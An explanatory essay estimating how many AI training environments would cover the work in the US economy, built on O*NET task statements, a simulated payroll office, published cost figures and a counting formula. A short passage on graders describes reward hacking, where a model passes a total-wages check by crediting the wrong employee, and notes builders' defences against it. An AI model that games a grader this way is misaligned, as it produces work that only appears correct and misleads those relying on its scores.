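# Estimating how many training environments would cover the work done in the economy

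## What an environment is and what the estimate is for

A training environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises some kind of work. It consists of the actions the model can take and the files, programs and data that respond to them. AI developers use environments for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training software changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The recent wave of RL for language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers now also buy simulations of ordinary offices, and some of the companies that build them say they want to cover every kind of work in the economy. Estimating how many environments that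 would take requires a definition of one environment, an inventory of work, and a rule for converting the inventory into a number of environments.

### How a model learns in a simulated payroll office

Payroll is a convenient example because so much of it happens on a screen. O*NET's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks*, a page in the US government's database of occupations, lists 21 duties, including reviewing time sheets and wage computations for discrepancies. It also lists the software these clerks use, such as Microsoft Excel, Intuit QuickBooks and the time-recording program Kronos Workforce Timekeeper. To train a model on this work, a builder would write working copies of a timekeeping program, a payroll program, an accounting program, a spreadsheet and a mailbox, and fill them with an invented company's records. Such products are already on sale. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*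 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a San Francisco startup, copies the software and tasks of jobs in finance, accounting and human resources so that AI developers can train models on them.

Inside the office, the builder sets training tasks. Each task has a prompt, which gives the model an objective, and a grader, the procedure that scores an attempt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to check the week's time sheets and correct any errors before pay goes out. The builder has planted one error. An employee on $20 an hour worked 46 hours and is owed $980, including time and a half for the six hours above 40, but the payroll program shows $920.

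To attempt the task, the model opens the time sheets, compares them with the payroll program, perhaps searches the mailbox for a message about a changed shift, and enters a correction. The software responds to each action roughly as the real product would, so a wrong entry can spoil a later step. When the model stops, the grader compares the payroll record with the known answer and awards 1 if everyone's pay is right and 0 otherwise.

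One attempt teaches little. The training software therefore starts the same task many times over, and the attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume groups of 64 attempts, the number they give for the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

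advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the words and actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It then repeats the cycle on other training tasks.

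If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Barber and Denain stress this in an interview study of 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments, published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A training task therefore stops being useful as the model improves, but the simulated office can be used for longer because the builder can plant a harder error in the same records.

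Some payroll duties, such as explaining a deduction to an unhappy employee, have no single right answer. The grader for these would probably be a second model applying a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually comes from an expert. Either kind of grader can fail. If the payroll grader checked only the company's total wage payment, a model could get full marks by adding the missing $60 to the wrong person's pay. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put robustness against it first when judging quality. According to Stanciuc, Plato addresses it by checking the steps an agent took as well as the result.

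### What counts as one environment

People in the industry use the word "environment" for things of very different sizes. In Barber and Denain's interviews, a copy of an office program such as Excel might support hundreds of training tasks. A coding environment more often holds just one, because setting up a repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project) in a given state is relatively easy. Some practitioners call each of these single-task packages an environment, while others use the word only for a whole collection of them. In traditional RL theory, by contrast, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is only a starting state.

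Another convention counts every sufficiently distinct training task as an environment, even when many tasks share the same basic set-up. The tasks must be distinct because a computer can generate unlimited grade-school arithmetic problems, and a strong model gains nothing from one more of them.

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write training material for AI developers, divides environments differently, into worlds, apps and tasks. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains the division in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk from 2026. A world is the body of messages, documents and spreadsheets that a real project or company would have. Apps are close copies of commercial software such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. Tasks are prompts with their graders. In Foody's example, lawyers from large firms write up a scenario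 from a project they worked on and outline the files and emails that belong to it. Mercor loads that material into copies of Google's office programs, and the lawyers write a question about one company's maximum liability and a rubric for the answer. The same apps can hold another world, and one world can support many tasks.

The payroll office shows how much the totals can differ. A builder might load the five programs with the records of two invented companies and write 150 training tasks for each company. Most of the 300 tasks repeat the same few errors with new names and amounts, and only 60 differ in a way that matters for learning. These figures are made up, but the definitions typically produce a similar spread.

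| What one counts as an environment | Total for the same stock |
|---|---|
| The simulated office as a whole | 1 |
| Each world (a company's records) | 2 |
| Each app | 5 |
| Each sufficiently distinct training task | 60 |
| Each training task | 300 |

Published figures have the same problem. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train an agent that uses a browser. Under the one-task convention, the coding tasks count as 24,667 environments. If "hundreds" means 300 and each website counts as one environment, the coding stock looks about 80 times larger. But if each website had 200 training tasks, the website stock would hold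 60,000 tasks, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used. Builders also combine apps, such as a chat program, a browser and a code editor, to make a more realistic job, and it is unclear whether the result is one environment or three.

Some forecasters count how long the tasks would take a person instead of counting environments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, start from DeepSeek-R1, whose 600,000 mathematics problems would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger, with the same number of attempts and repetitions, would need about 6,000 years of tasks, and they settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. This figure is useful for planning computing budgets, but it doesn't measure how varied the tasks are. A billion five-minute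 sums would take about 10,000 years, and so would nine million ten-hour projects.

The estimate counts settings. One environment is one set of actions, programs, files and data, however many training tasks it holds, so the payroll office counts once. Coding projects that use the same tools and differ only in the files loaded count together as one environment. Where companies' tools, data or rules differ so much that each company needs its own version, a later step accounts for those versions with a factor called the firm multiplier. The estimate counts settings rather than training tasks because an inventory of work lists kinds of work, and a setting matches a kind of work more closely than a single training task does. The number of training tasks also depends on how many the builder chooses to write and how soon they become too easy for the model.

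Under this convention, a builder could put every office program on one simulated computer and call it a single environment. The estimate therefore has to state how much work each environment covers, because the count is meaningless without it.

### The inventory, and who wants a count

The usual inventory is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has data on 923 occupations and describes the duties of each in short task statements, which it also links to successively broader groups of work activities. O*NET's *Task Statements* file for release 31.0 has 18,838 of these statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. For payroll clerks, they range from computing wages and deductions to coordinating charity campaigns that involve payroll deductions. Researchers use O*NET because it attempts to describe the whole economy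 in one format, and because its occupation codes follow the government's standard classification, so they can attach official figures on pay and employment. The inventory also changes between releases, which is one reason studies start from slightly different totals. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) records changes to 218 occupations in the August release alone.

Two of the companies most interested in covering all work sell environments. Mechanize, the startup behind the 10,000-year figure, launched in April 2025 with the aim of automating the entire economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), promised simulated environments that "capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs", and measured the market by total pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Mercor has a similar ambition. In the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Foody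 said the obstacle to automating everything people do on a laptop was covering "all the worlds, all the apps and all the tasks in the economy". In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced $750 million of new funding in November. Under the heading "Building for every profession", he pointed to more than 800 US occupations and to Deeptune, a company Mercor had acquired, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

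The commercial argument for building environments is that they replace a recurring cost with a fixed one. In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, Foody (2025) contrasts paying to file tax returns millions of times with paying once to teach a model to file them. On that view, the number of environments needed largely determines the cost of automating the economy.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* also counts coverage, but for tests of AI models rather than for training. It matches 29 benchmarks (standard tests) to O*NET and finds that 924 of 18,797 task statements, about 5%, correspond to at least five test questions. Mercor warns that an incomplete list of benchmarks biases the result downwards, and it also left out tests that the best models already pass. The map is still a good illustration of the method, but Mercor sells the missing material and so has an obvious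 interest in a large gap. Its statements about how much remains to be built are better evidence of its plans than of what models need.

AI developers want a count for budgeting. According to a press report that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. Developers pay for both settings and tasks. Kourabi and Patel put a website copy at about $20,000, while one of Epoch AI's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the chat program Slack. Training tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each. With 200 tasks at $1,000 each, the simple website would cost $220,000 in total, about nine tenths of it for tasks. The complex product would cost $500,000, of which $300,000 is for the software. The number of environments therefore matters most to buyers who need elaborate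 software. For simple environments, the number of training tasks is a better guide to the budget. Large buyers do order by the task, and Foody mentions one case of orders in the tens of thousands a month.

Computing costs have the same effect. Erdil and colleagues estimate that a training run makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer reuses the task five times. They conclude that developers will pay a few thousand dollars for a good task, because a cheap one wastes the computation. Mechanize would profit if its customers agreed. Most prices in Epoch AI's interviews were lower, though Foody's range for Mercor was $50 to $10,000.

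Most economic indices of how far AI might affect an occupation compare its tasks with what models can do now. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) looks ahead by assessing, for 17,951 O*NET task statements, how feasible it would be to build an environment in which a model could learn the task. Payroll and timekeeping clerks ranked third of 894 occupations, so they are a clear example but an unusually easy one, and a ratio that holds for payroll will often be too optimistic for the rest of the economy. The index ranks occupations by feasibility but doesn't count the environments needed. A count would be useful because, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out, the effect on employment depends partly on whether the wages saved cover the cost of building the environment.

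### The skeleton of the estimate

In words, the estimate takes the number of units of work in the inventory, keeps the share that software can simulate and a grader can score, divides by the number of units that one environment serves, and multiplies by the number of versions that differences between firms make necessary. As a formula:

**E = (N × p ÷ k) × m**

Here E is the number of environments, N the number of units in the inventory, p the share of those units that pass both tests, k the average number of units one environment serves, and m the firm multiplier. Multiplying the separate pass rates for the two tests would usually make p too small, because work that is easy to simulate is often easy to grade as well.

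In a payroll example, again with invented values, 14 of the 21 task statements pass both tests and each simulated office serves seven of them, so the occupation needs two environments. If payroll departments differ enough to require five versions of each, it needs ten. In practice, one office would also serve statements from neighbouring occupations, such as bookkeeping, so adding up separate totals for each occupation would count that office more than once. To avoid this, k has to come from grouping task statements across the whole inventory.

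Because the terms multiply and divide, a tenfold error in any of them becomes a tenfold error in the answer. N and p leave limited room for such errors, because the inventory has a known length and a share cannot exceed one, though it can be very small. The values of k and m are much less certain, and the sellers' own statements point to different values for both. Barnett and colleagues expect that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. If they are right, each environment covers a lot of work that nobody simulated, and k is large. Foody's talk of covering the full range of worlds, apps and tasks makes sense only if k is fairly small. His fixed-cost argument works best when m is close to one, so that a builder teaches payroll once for everybody. Yet he also writes that professional work depends on each company's own systems,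 policies and standards, and that an agent without this knowledge fails.

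## Choosing the level of O*NET to count

The first term in the formula, N, depends on what counts as a unit of work. O*NET describes work at five levels of detail. The broadest has 41 units for the whole economy and the narrowest has 18,838, so the choice affects every later step.

### The five levels and the links between them

O*NET's *Occupation Data* file has 1,016 occupation titles, but only 923 have data. In release 31.0, from August 2026, those 923 have about 20 task statements each.

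A separate hierarchy groups the statements across occupations. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), which documents the May release, 30.3, lists 2,087 detailed work activities (DWAs) and 332 intermediate ones. Above these are 41 generalized activities. O*NET's *DWA Reference* for release 28.2 gives the same number of detailed activities. O*NET revised the detailed activities of 205 occupations in August, so the current total may differ slightly.

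The activities form a tree, in which each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity and each intermediate activity belongs to exactly one generalized activity. The codes show this structure, since each unit's code begins with the code of the unit above it, as O*NET's *Content Model Reference* explains. For example, the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions" (4.A.1.a.1.a) falls under the generalized activity "Getting Information" (4.A.1.a.1).

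Task statements attach to this tree more loosely, since one statement can link to several detailed activities and each detailed activity links to several statements. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file for release 31.0 contains 24,087 links, an average of about 1.3 activities per statement and, if the number of activities has not changed since May, 11.5 statements per activity.

This many-to-many linking makes it easy to count the same work twice. Adding up the number of statements under each detailed activity gives 24,087, which is 28% more than the actual number of statements. A sum of wages would also double-count unless it divided the pay for each statement among its activities. The links also make coverage ambiguous. If a payroll statement is linked to both calculation and data entry, an environment that teaches only data entry covers part of it. Here it is safer to count a statement as covered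 only when the model has practised all its activities, because a clerk who correctly enters a miscalculated wage has not done the job.

The links also change faster than the statements. Release 30.3 had 18,796 statements and 23,850 links, and the next release had 42 more statements and 237 more links. A count by activity can therefore change when analysts regroup the work, even if the work itself stays the same.

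### How O*NET made the levels

O*NET surveys workers, and in some occupations experts, about its task statements. Its *Task Ratings* file records the answers on three scales. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is an average score out of 5. Frequency has seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its importance is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

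The samples can be small. In an example from the data dictionary, about 83% of respondents performed a certain duty daily, but only 61 people answered, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 96%. Ratings like these can separate central duties from marginal ones, but they are weak evidence of exactly how often people perform a duty.

The detailed activities have a different origin. According to an early O*NET project document, Labor Department staff wanted descriptions of work for career websites that were more detailed than the generalized activities but less detailed than the task statements. They had a database of skill statements from Oregon, which still needed editing to remove duplicates and standardize the language. O*NET's *Summary Report* (2003) describes the resulting detailed activities. The current system dates from the Work Activities Project, which *O*NET Work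 Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes as an effort to update the detailed activities and make them more useful for career exploration and human resources. Occupational analysts, rather than surveyed workers, now update them.

That purpose explains much of where the activities are useful and where they fall short. A bank teller looking for a new career may find it useful to know that library assistants also calculate charges. But someone building training environments needs to know which programs and records each job uses, and an activity's name rarely includes that. O*NET lists software, in 31,821 entries as of May 2026, but it links those entries to occupations. No file links a task statement or an activity to its tools, so whoever makes the estimate has to supply that information.

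Respondents rate generalized activities directly, both for importance to their occupation and for the level of skill the occupation requires. An occupation can therefore have a score for "Working with Computers" even if none of its task statements is linked to that part of the tree.

### Tracing one payroll duty through the levels

One of the payroll clerks' task statements is "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers". The page of the same name on Singulariki, a website that republishes O*NET 30.3 alongside other data, lists it as a core statement with an importance of 4.7 and a relevance of about 87%. O*NET links the statement to two detailed activities because it describes two actions, so it reaches the top of the tree by two routes.

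| Level | Calculation | Data entry |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed activity | Calculate financial data (13 occupations) | Enter information into databases or software programs (25 occupations) |
| Intermediate activity | Calculate financial data (22 occupations) | Process digital or online data (67 occupations) |
| Generalized activity | Estimating the Quantifiable Characteristics of Products, Events, or Information | Working with Computers |

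Singulariki lists 17 task statements under *Calculate financial data*. Some are close to payroll, such as a bookkeeper's calculation of interest and balances, but others are much further away. Government interviewers work out how much a family should receive in food stamps, and library assistants inspect returned books and compute the fines. The intermediate activity of the same name also includes calculating tax, drawing up debt repayment schedules and computing gaming wins and losses. Its 22 occupations therefore include tax preparers, loan officers, customs officers and gambling dealers.

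The data-entry side is more varied, even at the lowest level. The 33 statements in Singulariki's *Enter information into databases or software programs* include entering prescriptions at a pharmacy, scanning parcels on a mail route, reading gas meters, searching databases of protein sequences and giving home buyers virtual tours. One level up, "Process digital or online data" links to 67 occupations. At the top level, Singulariki's *Working with Computers* shows six intermediate activities, which together link to at most 184 occupations. But the survey rates 894 occupations on this generalized activity, and astronomers, audiologists and sound engineering technicians are among those with the highest scores.

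O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, provides a check on the lowest grouping. For the same payroll statement, it lists 32 other occupations with closely related tasks, the same number that the two detailed activities produce when duplicates are removed. Those occupations contribute 47 statements, but only one mentions payroll, and it describes how treasurers and controllers compute, withhold and account for payroll deductions.

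The two activities also leave out an obvious match, the bookkeeping clerks' statement "Prepare and process payroll information". The detailed activities thus group payroll calculation with library fines but not with the payroll processing that bookkeeping clerks do.

### Judging each level as a unit for environments

One way to check a level is to list the programs and records that a simulation of each unit would need. If many units need the same ones, the level is too narrow and the count will be too high. The count will be too low if the level is so broad that a single unit needs several unrelated sets.

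The table shows the average number of task statements per unit. Anyone who assigns one environment to every unit is assuming that k, the number of statements one environment serves, equals this average.

| Level | Units | Task statements per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,838 | 1 |
| Occupations with data | 923 | 20 |
| Detailed activities | 2,087 | 9 |
| Intermediate activities | 332 | 57 |
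| Generalized activities | 41 | 459 |

(The activity totals are those of release 30.3. Counting every link separately would raise the figure for detailed activities to 11.5.)

Counting one environment per occupation is convenient because official pay figures are grouped by occupation and companies that sell environments describe their plans in terms of professions. It works fairly well for payroll clerks, who use the same few programs for most of their duties. It works badly for library assistants, whose duties include calculating fines, repairing books and designing the library's website. It also means building similar accounting software for payroll clerks, bookkeepers and treasurers. The count can therefore be too low where one occupation needs several environments and too high where several occupations could share one. A total of about 900 might look plausible only because these errors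 partly cancel.

Task statements are the most specific units. They usually name the object of the work and sometimes the tool, and each is listed under only one occupation. Their weakness is that they repeat similar work. For payroll clerks, O*NET has separate statements for verifying attendance and hours worked, reviewing time sheets for discrepancies, and compiling payroll data from time sheets. All three tasks could be done in one office with the same time sheets and programs. The treasurers' statement about payroll deductions and the bookkeepers' statement about payroll processing would probably fit in that office too. A builder who made one environment for each statement would build the same office at least five times.

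Even so, the number of distinct settings could exceed 18,838, because a broad statement may need more than one environment. One statement for bookkeepers covers general office duties, including filing, answering telephones and routine correspondence, while one for mail carriers covers only scanning labels to confirm receipt.

Counting detailed activities removes some of the repetition, uses standard language, and gives a total of about 2,000, which a large company could plausibly plan for. The grouping may well be right for an activity with a narrow object, but the task statements under many activities share only a verb. A model that has learned to enter prescriptions has practised typing into a form, but it may have learned nothing about the codes in a court calendar or the layout of a protein database. If a model were trained on some of the statements under such an activity, it would probably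 improve on those and change little on the rest, which would be a sign that the activity is too broad to count as one unit.

The intermediate and generalized activities fail the check more clearly. No single set of programs would serve both a tax preparer and a gambling dealer. The generalized activity "Getting Information" matters to payroll clerks, but it also covers reviewing art materials and studying musical compositions. Its skill scale in O*NET's *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021) runs from following a blueprint to studying international tax laws. To build an environment for it, a developer would have to choose what information to get and for what purpose, and the result would be much closer to a task statement. The broad levels are still useful for reporting results. A developer could use the 41 generalized activities to see that its environments include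 plenty of data processing and hardly any negotiation.

In principle, the level need not change the answer, because the formula divides N by k. If one environment serves nine statements on average, then 18,838 statements need about 2,090 environments, almost the same as one for each of the 2,087 detailed activities. (These figures leave out the share of work that fails the two tests and the differences between firms.) But the estimate will be wrong if N comes from one level and k from another. In the previous section's invented payroll example, one environment served seven statements. Dividing the 18,838 statements by seven gives about 2,690 environments, while dividing the 2,087 detailed activities by seven gives about 300, a ninefold error that no later step would reveal.

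Task statements are the best starting point, mainly because the errors they introduce are easier to fix. If they are too narrow, a later step can merge those that share programs and records. Detailed activities already group the statements, so an analyst who starts with them can separate payroll from library fines only by going back to the statements. The estimate therefore sets N to the number of task statements and accounts for merging through k, which will come from comparing the work itself. Detailed activities can suggest which statements might belong together, but they can't settle it. A search only within each activity would never match the payroll clerk's tasks with the bookkeeper's.

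### Why published totals differ

Published totals for O*NET task statements include 17,951, 18,796 (May 2026 release) and 18,838 (August 2026 release). Mercor's total of 18,797 is one more than the May figure.

The smallest total, the 17,951 statements that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink assessed, probably includes only statements with ratings. The ratings file in release 30.3 had 161,559 rows, nine for each rated statement (seven for the frequency categories and one each for importance and relevance). Dividing by nine gives exactly 17,951. The August ratings file has 165,780 rows, so the same filter would now leave 18,420 statements in 911 occupations.

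The filter removed only about 5% of the statements in May, a small error compared with the uncertainty in k. But the unrated statements it removed were not a random sample. They included newly written cardiology duties, such as calculating valve areas from blood flow measurements. A study restricted to rated statements can therefore miss whole specialties that O*NET has recently revised.

Counting only core statements would remove different work. Singulariki's *Compute, withhold, and account for all payroll deductions* classes this duty as supplemental for treasurers because only about 28% of them consider it relevant to their job. Dropping it does little harm, since the payroll clerks' statements cover similar work. But a rare duty with no counterpart in another occupation would be missing from the estimate.

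Some researchers may also merge identical sentences, since a sentence that appears under two occupations has two identification numbers and counts twice. Merging would lower the total, but it isn't needed to explain any of the three published figures. It would also miss most of the repetition that matters here, because the payroll duties of clerks, bookkeepers and treasurers are all worded differently. The estimate starts from all 18,838 statements and uses the 18,420 rated ones only where a calculation requires importance or frequency ratings.

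## Checking what O*NET leaves out

The 18,838 task statements cover only the duties that O*NET's surveys and analysts have found. A duty can be missing because it is new, too few workers perform it, or nobody thought to report it. Other parts of a job, such as dealing with interruptions, don't fit into a list of duties. Estimating the number of environments requires knowing roughly how much is missing and whether covering it would take more environments or only better ones.

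### What workers wrote in

O*NET invites the workers it surveys to add tasks that are missing from their occupation's list. *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements* (Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach, 2002) reviewed the existing tasks for a sample of occupations, analyzed the tasks workers had written in, and recommended a standard procedure for handling them.

The share of written-in tasks that are unlisted can be much larger than the share of all work that the lists miss, because people write something in only when they think something is missing. Suppose 50 payroll clerks rate their list of 21 duties and four of them write something in. Two describe the same unlisted duty, one describes a duty already on the list, and one writes something that isn't a task. Two thirds of the written-in tasks are unlisted, but the list lacks only one duty out of 22, or less than 5%.

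Write-ins can also understate the gap, because respondents can skip the question and may not think of habits such as checking with a colleague as tasks. Counting write-ins doesn't measure how much time the missing tasks take either, so write-ins can reveal that a list has gaps but not how large they are.

### Why uncommon duties drop off the list

O*NET also removes statements. Release 29.0, in August 2024, raised the minimum relevance rating for a statement from 10% to 25%, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The change affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, plus an unstated number in the 80 occupations with new ratings that year. The 466 are about 2.5% of the 18,796 statements in release 29.0.

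The rule drops some of the long tail, the many kinds of work that each account for a very small share of total pay. It is based on the share of an occupation's workers who perform a duty, not on how many people that is or how serious a mistake would be. The United States had 161,100 payroll clerks in 2024. The rule would drop a duty that 20% of them (about 32,000 people) performed, but keep a duty performed by everyone in an occupation of 2,000.

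Occupations whose members specialize can lose the most. If an occupation had ten specialties, each with a tenth of the workers, no duty unique to one specialty would reach 25%. The list would keep only the duties the specialists share, such as writing reports, even if they spent most of their time on other things.

When samples are small, whether a duty passes depends partly on chance. For one engineering occupation in release 29.0, O*NET recorded 20 respondents, so at least five of them must report a duty for it to pass. If 30% of the profession performs the duty, a random sample of 20 will include fewer than five people who do so about 24% of the time. Under the old rule, which required two respondents, the duty would have failed less than 1% of the time.

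### How slowly new work gets in

*Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database* (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025) describes how a written-in task joins the main list. Analysts look for duties that several respondents mentioned, combine them into one statement, and publish it in a separate file of "emerging tasks". The next survey of that occupation includes the statement, and O*NET keeps it if it reaches the 25% minimum. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates some of the analysts' review. That makes sorting faster, but the statement still has to wait for the next survey.

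In each of the nine yearly rounds up to August 2024, O*NET updated task ratings for 80 to 116 occupations. At 100 a year, covering all 923 occupations takes about nine years. If a duty begins just after an occupation is surveyed, nine years could pass before a worker writes it in and another nine before it is confirmed. The emerging-task list for release 30.2, from February 2026, still had entries from June 2008 about sweeping the salon floor and folding towels, and one from 2007 about relining furnaces.

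O*NET's general figures on updates look more favorable. O*NET reports that an average of 848 occupations a year had updates between 2016 and 2025, but this counts changes to any category of data, including job titles and software. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2024) gives 853 occupations with published survey data, 738 of them updated more than once. An archived copy of the payroll clerks' page from May 2009 still carried O*NET's label "Updated 2004", and the page's software list still includes Netscape Navigator, a web browser from the 1990s. Updates have recently sped up. O*NET updated task ratings for 205 occupations in August 2026. If that rate continued, the cycle would shorten to four and a half years.

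Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) also note O*NET's infrequent updates and small samples. In *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, they use more than 155 million online job advertisements instead. Their software searches the advertisements for tasks that O*NET already lists, so it gives more up-to-date evidence about those tasks than about work O*NET leaves out. A National Research Council panel also reviewed the database in *A Database for a Changing Economy*, edited by Tippins and Hilton (2010), but that was long before the 25% rule.

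Job titles can change faster than task lists. Before the drone project, Lewis and colleagues found titles such as "Drone Operator" and "Commercial Drone Technician" in the database, but no task statements about drones. New titles are therefore a useful sign that a task list may be out of date, but they are poor units to count because an employer can rename a job without changing the work.

### Putting a number on the gap

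O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file had 338 entries in release 31.0, compared with 352 in release 24.2 and 236 in release 27.1. Some entries only revise an existing statement, so the file contains slightly fewer than 338 new tasks. O*NET is almost certainly missing more tasks than that, because a task is added only after somebody reports it and analysts agree.

The drone project's figure is much higher. Lewis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the title, description and task list of each of the 923 occupations and asked for additional tasks, especially emerging ones. GPT-4 produced 9,366, about ten per occupation. It produced at least seven for every occupation, which suggests that the total partly reflects how a language model responds to such a request.

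The researchers then followed up the suggestions about drones, selecting 103 candidates. Two analysts removed 41 for reasons such as repeating a listed task or describing work the occupation was unlikely to do. Twelve drone specialists reviewed the remaining 62, and O*NET published 55 of them, or about 53% of the original 103, two as revisions of existing statements. If the same share of all 9,366 passed review, O*NET would be missing about 5,000 statements.

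| Evidence | Statements | Share of the 18,838 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging-task file | 338 | 1.8% |
| Statements affected by the 25% rule outside the resurveyed occupations | 466 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4's suggestions, at the survival rate for drones | about 5,000 | 27% |
| All of GPT-4's suggestions | 9,366 | 50% |

The figure of 5,000 is probably too high. The researchers chose drones because the lists had nothing on them, so few suggestions would have repeated existing statements, but many more would on other subjects. The reviewers were also experts on drones rather than on each occupation, and the new statements still have to reach 25% in a survey of workers.

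Adding the first two rows gives a low estimate of about 4%, and adding the second and third gives a high estimate of about 29%. On that basis, a complete list would have between 19,600 and 24,300 statements. This rough range covers only work that somebody could describe in a task statement.

### More environments, or longer and more social ones

The estimate counts settings, so work missing from O*NET requires another environment only if it needs programs, records or actions that no existing environment has. Otherwise, the builder can add a training task, make a task longer, or add simulated people. These changes can be expensive, but they don't affect the count.

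New work is the most likely to need new environments. To practise surveying a site by drone, a model would need a flight simulator or at least drone-control software, which a simulated payroll office doesn't have. But the number of statements overstates the number of new environments needed, because many of the 55 drone statements describe the same few activities, such as inspecting structures, mapping land and filming from the air. A new payroll regulation wouldn't need a new environment, since the builder could change the rules in the simulated payroll office and write new training tasks.

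Rare but costly duties usually need new training tasks rather than new environments. Once in several years, a payroll department might have to repeat an entire pay run because the bank rejected the payment file. The clerk handles this with the same programs and records used every week, so a builder can create the emergency by changing the starting conditions. A rare duty needs its own environment only when it has its own tools, such as a program that only a specialist in the occupation uses. The 25% rule tends to remove duties of this kind.

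Coordination is harder to see in the inventory because it takes place inside other tasks. For example, the clerk who finds six unpaid hours of overtime may have to ask a supervisor whether the employee worked them, and may not get a reply until the afternoon. Meanwhile, a manager asks for a leave balance and a new employee's forms arrive. The clerk must decide what to do first and remember to return to the overtime. O*NET has a statement for each of these duties, but none for prioritizing them and keeping track of the unfinished ones.

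Foody, Mercor's chief executive, thinks training has largely neglected this part of work. In a talk published by Sequoia Capital, he said he likes to ask people what percentage of their tasks require interacting with others, and that most answer 60 or 70%. He estimated that only about 1% of evaluations measure how well models do this. Both figures are informal, and he cited no survey. His question also doesn't specify whether a short message to a colleague counts as interaction. Mercor has a commercial interest in the answer because it is planning for "virtual coworkers", which Foody named as one of the next large changes in training data.

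Survey evidence supports the general point but not the percentage. Among the payroll clerks O*NET surveyed, 83% had face-to-face discussions every day, 72% used the telephone every day, and 67% called working with a group or team extremely important. These are percentages of workers, so they don't measure what share of tasks involves other people. By contrast, only three of the 21 task statements plainly consist of dealing with people: answering questions about pay, training employees on the timekeeping system and coordinating charity campaigns. The total rises to six, or 29%, if it includes collecting timecards, verifying employment and reporting to other departments. The survey answers and the task statements are compatible if clerks do much of their talking during tasks that the list describes as paperwork.

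Researchers who study job performance have a similar concern. HumRRO, a research organization that works on O*NET, reports on a review of 19 prominent studies of AI's effect on work. Most of the studies focused on tasks and paid less attention to collaboration, helping others and adapting to change. O*NET may soon offer better data on this, because in September 2026 it announced a plan to expand its description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81, with additions such as digital collaboration and workload demands.

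Accounting for coordination mostly means adding simulated people to environments the estimate already includes. The payroll office would need a supervisor who answers late, a manager who interrupts, and a clock that keeps running. A builder could reuse much of the software behind these characters in other offices, though each character would have to know different things. The main exception would be work that consists entirely of conversation, such as mediation, but O*NET already lists much of that work separately.

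The list also leaves out how tasks fit together in a job. A payroll clerk reviews time sheets, computes wages, issues pay, reconciles the totals with the bank and files the tax return, and each step depends on the ones before. If a model performs each of the five steps correctly 95% of the time, it completes the whole sequence correctly only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), assuming the errors are independent and no later step catches them. A count of covered task statements would include all five steps but would not reflect this loss.

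Longer training tasks are the natural remedy. For example, the model could run payroll for a whole quarter and deal with the results of its own early mistakes, instead of correcting one week's time sheets. Foody said agents mostly don't train on tasks that take over ten hours, and that builders need to start making tasks that would take a person 100 or 1,000 hours. Longer tasks would raise the cost of training considerably but wouldn't require new settings. Where a sequence crosses departments, a builder may have to connect two environments, which takes more engineering but doesn't add a new kind of work to cover.

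### When the missing work resembles the listed work

An incomplete inventory can still give a good count. If the missing tasks use the same programs and records as the listed ones, environments for the listed tasks will cover them too. N and k in the formula then rise together, so the number of environments stays the same.

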